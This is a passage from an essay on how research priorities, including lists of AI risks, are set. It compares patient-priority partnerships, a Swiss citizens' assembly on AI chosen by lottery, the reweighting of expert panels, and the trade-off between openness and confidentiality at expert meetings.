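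The comparison may overstate this gap, because a trial registry can miss other kinds of research that suit non-drug treatments better. Crowe had also helped run such partnerships. But the process did bring in at least one neglected question. The asthma partnership's members strongly supported research on breathing exercises, and a leading lung researcher said the idea would never have emerged otherwise. A funder then paid for a trial.

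Getting a question onto a list of research priorities is often easier than getting researchers to study it. Bish, Gibson and colleagues (2026) matched 452 British studies against the James Lind Alliance's 23 priorities for childhood cancer. Of the nearly £113 million the studies had received since January 2020, £94.2 million went to those that addressed the top priority, more effective and kinder treatments. Five priorities had received nothing, including a better experience in hospital, which children had ranked first.

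These figures don't show that the partnership redirected the money. It launched its survey only in 2020, so funders awarded some of the grants before the list existed. The top priority is also so broad that most laboratory work on treatments fits it, and 85% of the studies matched to it had not reached testing on patients. By contrast, better hospital food and open visiting, two of the examples under the children's first choice, may depend more on a hospital's decision than on a research grant.

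Staley and colleagues interviewed 20 people who had taken part in partnerships or worked with their lists. They found that a priority was more likely to influence funders if it fitted what the funders already supported, and that inviting funders to meetings was not enough to influence them. In the partnership on chronic Lyme disease, whose cause and treatment doctors dispute, the organisers could not recruit any clinical researchers to the steering group. Seven years later, nobody in Britain had studied its priorities.

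A narrower group had more success in children's emergency medicine. A research network in Britain and Ireland chose its priorities in 2015 by asking only its own members, who would also do the research. They have since studied most of those priorities, according to *Refreshing the paediatric emergency medicine research priorities across the UK and Ireland*. The network has now repeated the exercise with patients and families, whose absence it considered a weakness of the first list. For AI risks, too, the researchers and funders expected to act on a list may need to take part, even if other people choose the questions.

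### Choosing citizens by lottery

A lottery goes further, removing most of the organiser's control over which people attend. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an assembly held in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025, for which the Swiss statistical office supplied 7,000 random addresses. Of the people who received a letter, 734 answered a survey, and 177 of those volunteered for the assembly. The organisers drew 40 of these volunteers at random, adjusting each person's chances so that the group would resemble the population in age, sex, education and politics.

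| | Survey respondents | Volunteers | Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 734 | 177 | 40 |
| With higher education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| On the political right (8 to 10 on a scale of 0 to 10) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |

The adjustment worked well for education and less well for politics. It couldn't correct for interest in the subject, because everyone in the draw had already agreed to spend two weekends discussing AI.

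Participants spent the first day learning about AI, then chose five issues and wrote 20 proposals. Some proposals reflected concerns similar to those of experts, such as cybercrime and AI's effects on jobs. Participants also wanted labels for work made by humans, protection for human contact, and the freedom not to use AI at all, none of which closely matches a leading item in the expert rankings of AI risks and research. But they chose no issue specifically about biological weapons, a risk that few people outside the field could assess.

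The earlier survey asked about six possible problems, and 81% of respondents were very or extremely concerned about malicious uses such as hacking, more than about any other problem. The Delphi panel's most common concern was also cyberattacks and weapons. As in the medical studies, people seem to disagree less when they score a fixed list than when they write their own.

The host can still influence a randomly selected group. The EPFL AI Center is part of a technical university, and one of the assembly's themes was long-term funding for research. The citizens may have come up with this theme themselves, since 57% of the survey's respondents already trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies. An assembly hosted by a trade union would be a useful comparison.

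Belgium held a similar panel in 2024, with 60 randomly chosen citizens. According to Press Club, they raised deepfakes and AI's effect on the environment as concerns that EU policy did not cover sufficiently. The Belgian Foreign Ministry organised the panel and chose AI as its theme, so the citizens could set priorities within AI but could not prioritise a different subject.

### Reweighting the people who came

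An organiser who already has a lopsided panel can give some answers more weight. Suppose that 79% of a panel work in Europe or North America and rate a risk 3.4 out of 5, while the other 21% rate it 3.9. The shares are those of the Delphi study, but the ratings are invented. The plain mean is

0.79 × 3.4 + 0.21 × 3.9 ≈ 3.51.

If the two groups count equally, it is

(3.4 + 3.9) / 2 = 3.65.

The difference of about 0.14 is larger than the 0.05 points that separated the first and fifth risks in the Delphi study's severity ranking. If the other risks kept their scores, reweighting could move this one past several of them.

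The result becomes less precise because it relies more on fewer people. The Delphi study had 167 experts from Europe and North America and 44 from elsewhere. If opinions vary equally within both groups, giving the groups equal weight makes the average only as precise as one from

4 / (1/167 + 1/44) ≈ 139

people instead of 211. The problem is much worse for very small groups. If Africa received a fifth of the weight, each of the two experts who worked there would determine 10% of the result, and nobody would know whether their colleagues agreed with them.

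Reweighting also can't supply a view that nobody on the panel holds, because a weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest ratings given. If the highest rating is 3.9, no weights can produce a 4.5, even if everyone the organisers didn't invite would have said 5. Reweighting can't account for a risk that nobody listed either, because that risk has no ratings.

### Cheaper changes to a single meeting

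An organiser who can't run eight panels or a lottery can still publish how they invited people and which topics they ruled out of scope. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that people who work on topics outside a field's boundary are less likely to count as its experts or to take part in political discussions about it. Ruling a topic out of scope can therefore also narrow the guest list.

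One proposal would define AI safety as all research that aims to reduce harm from AI, including bias and loss of privacy, which safety researchers often treat as marginal. This would remove an arbitrary distinction, but a two-day meeting still couldn't cover every harm. Organisers could at least say which topics they left out and why. The British government did this before the Bletchley Park summit, which allowed critics to challenge its choice.

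Asking people to suggest risks before anyone writes a draft also takes little effort, since a short survey with one open question may be enough. Britain's guideline agency, NICE, consults outside groups on a guideline's draft scope, again while choosing panel members, and again on the full draft. Fretheim and colleagues recommend this kind of early consultation but found no research on which method works best.

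Minority reports preserve views that a consensus text would leave out. The rules for the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) allow the writers to note dissenting views if differences remain. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* recommended letting an advisory council add dissenting footnotes to the annual report. If a risk needs 90% support to be listed, organisers should also publish the risks that fell just short, because one with 85% support would otherwise go unreported. These measures do not help people who did not attend, and a lone dissenter may be easy to identify even if unnamed.

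### What openness costs

Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to publish meeting summaries and records of its deliberations. Similar records from a closed expert meeting would make employees of rival AI companies less willing to speak candidly. Publishing the invitation criteria, excluded topics and vote counts carries much less risk of this, because it doesn't reveal who said what.

Security sets a firmer limit, as it did for the workshop on protecting AI systems. Parallel panels on such a subject would be hard to arrange if only a few dozen people had the necessary knowledge and security clearance. The organisers could still publish broad categories of excluded topics, such as insider theft, without describing any weakness.

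Wider participation also takes time and money. The Swiss organisers sent 7,000 letters to fill 40 places. The UN took almost five months to go from opening its call to appointing the panel. The UN's climate panel, which gives governments a large role in reviewing its reports, takes six to seven years to complete each cycle, according to Oweke. A list of AI risks that took that long would be out of date before anyone could use it.

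Adding people can also dilute expertise. Fretheim and colleagues report that groups with fewer than about six members are less reliable, that groups gain little from growing beyond about 12, and that large groups are harder to coordinate. They advise training newcomers, which adds to the cost. A wider mix also doesn't guarantee better answers, as the English experiment with family doctors showed.

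Specialists have weaknesses too. Fretheim and colleagues describe research in which clinical experts often gave advice that conflicted with trial results. In another study, authors with more expertise held stronger opinions before reviewing the evidence and used less systematic methods.

The case for a closed meeting is strongest when people need to share dangerous or embarrassing facts, or to solve a technical problem that few others understand. It is weaker when they decide which harms deserve research money, because that choice depends partly on values and affects people who were not invited. Even then, the discussion can stay private. Two organisers could each invite their own guests, hold separate meetings under the Chatham House Rule and publish both lists.
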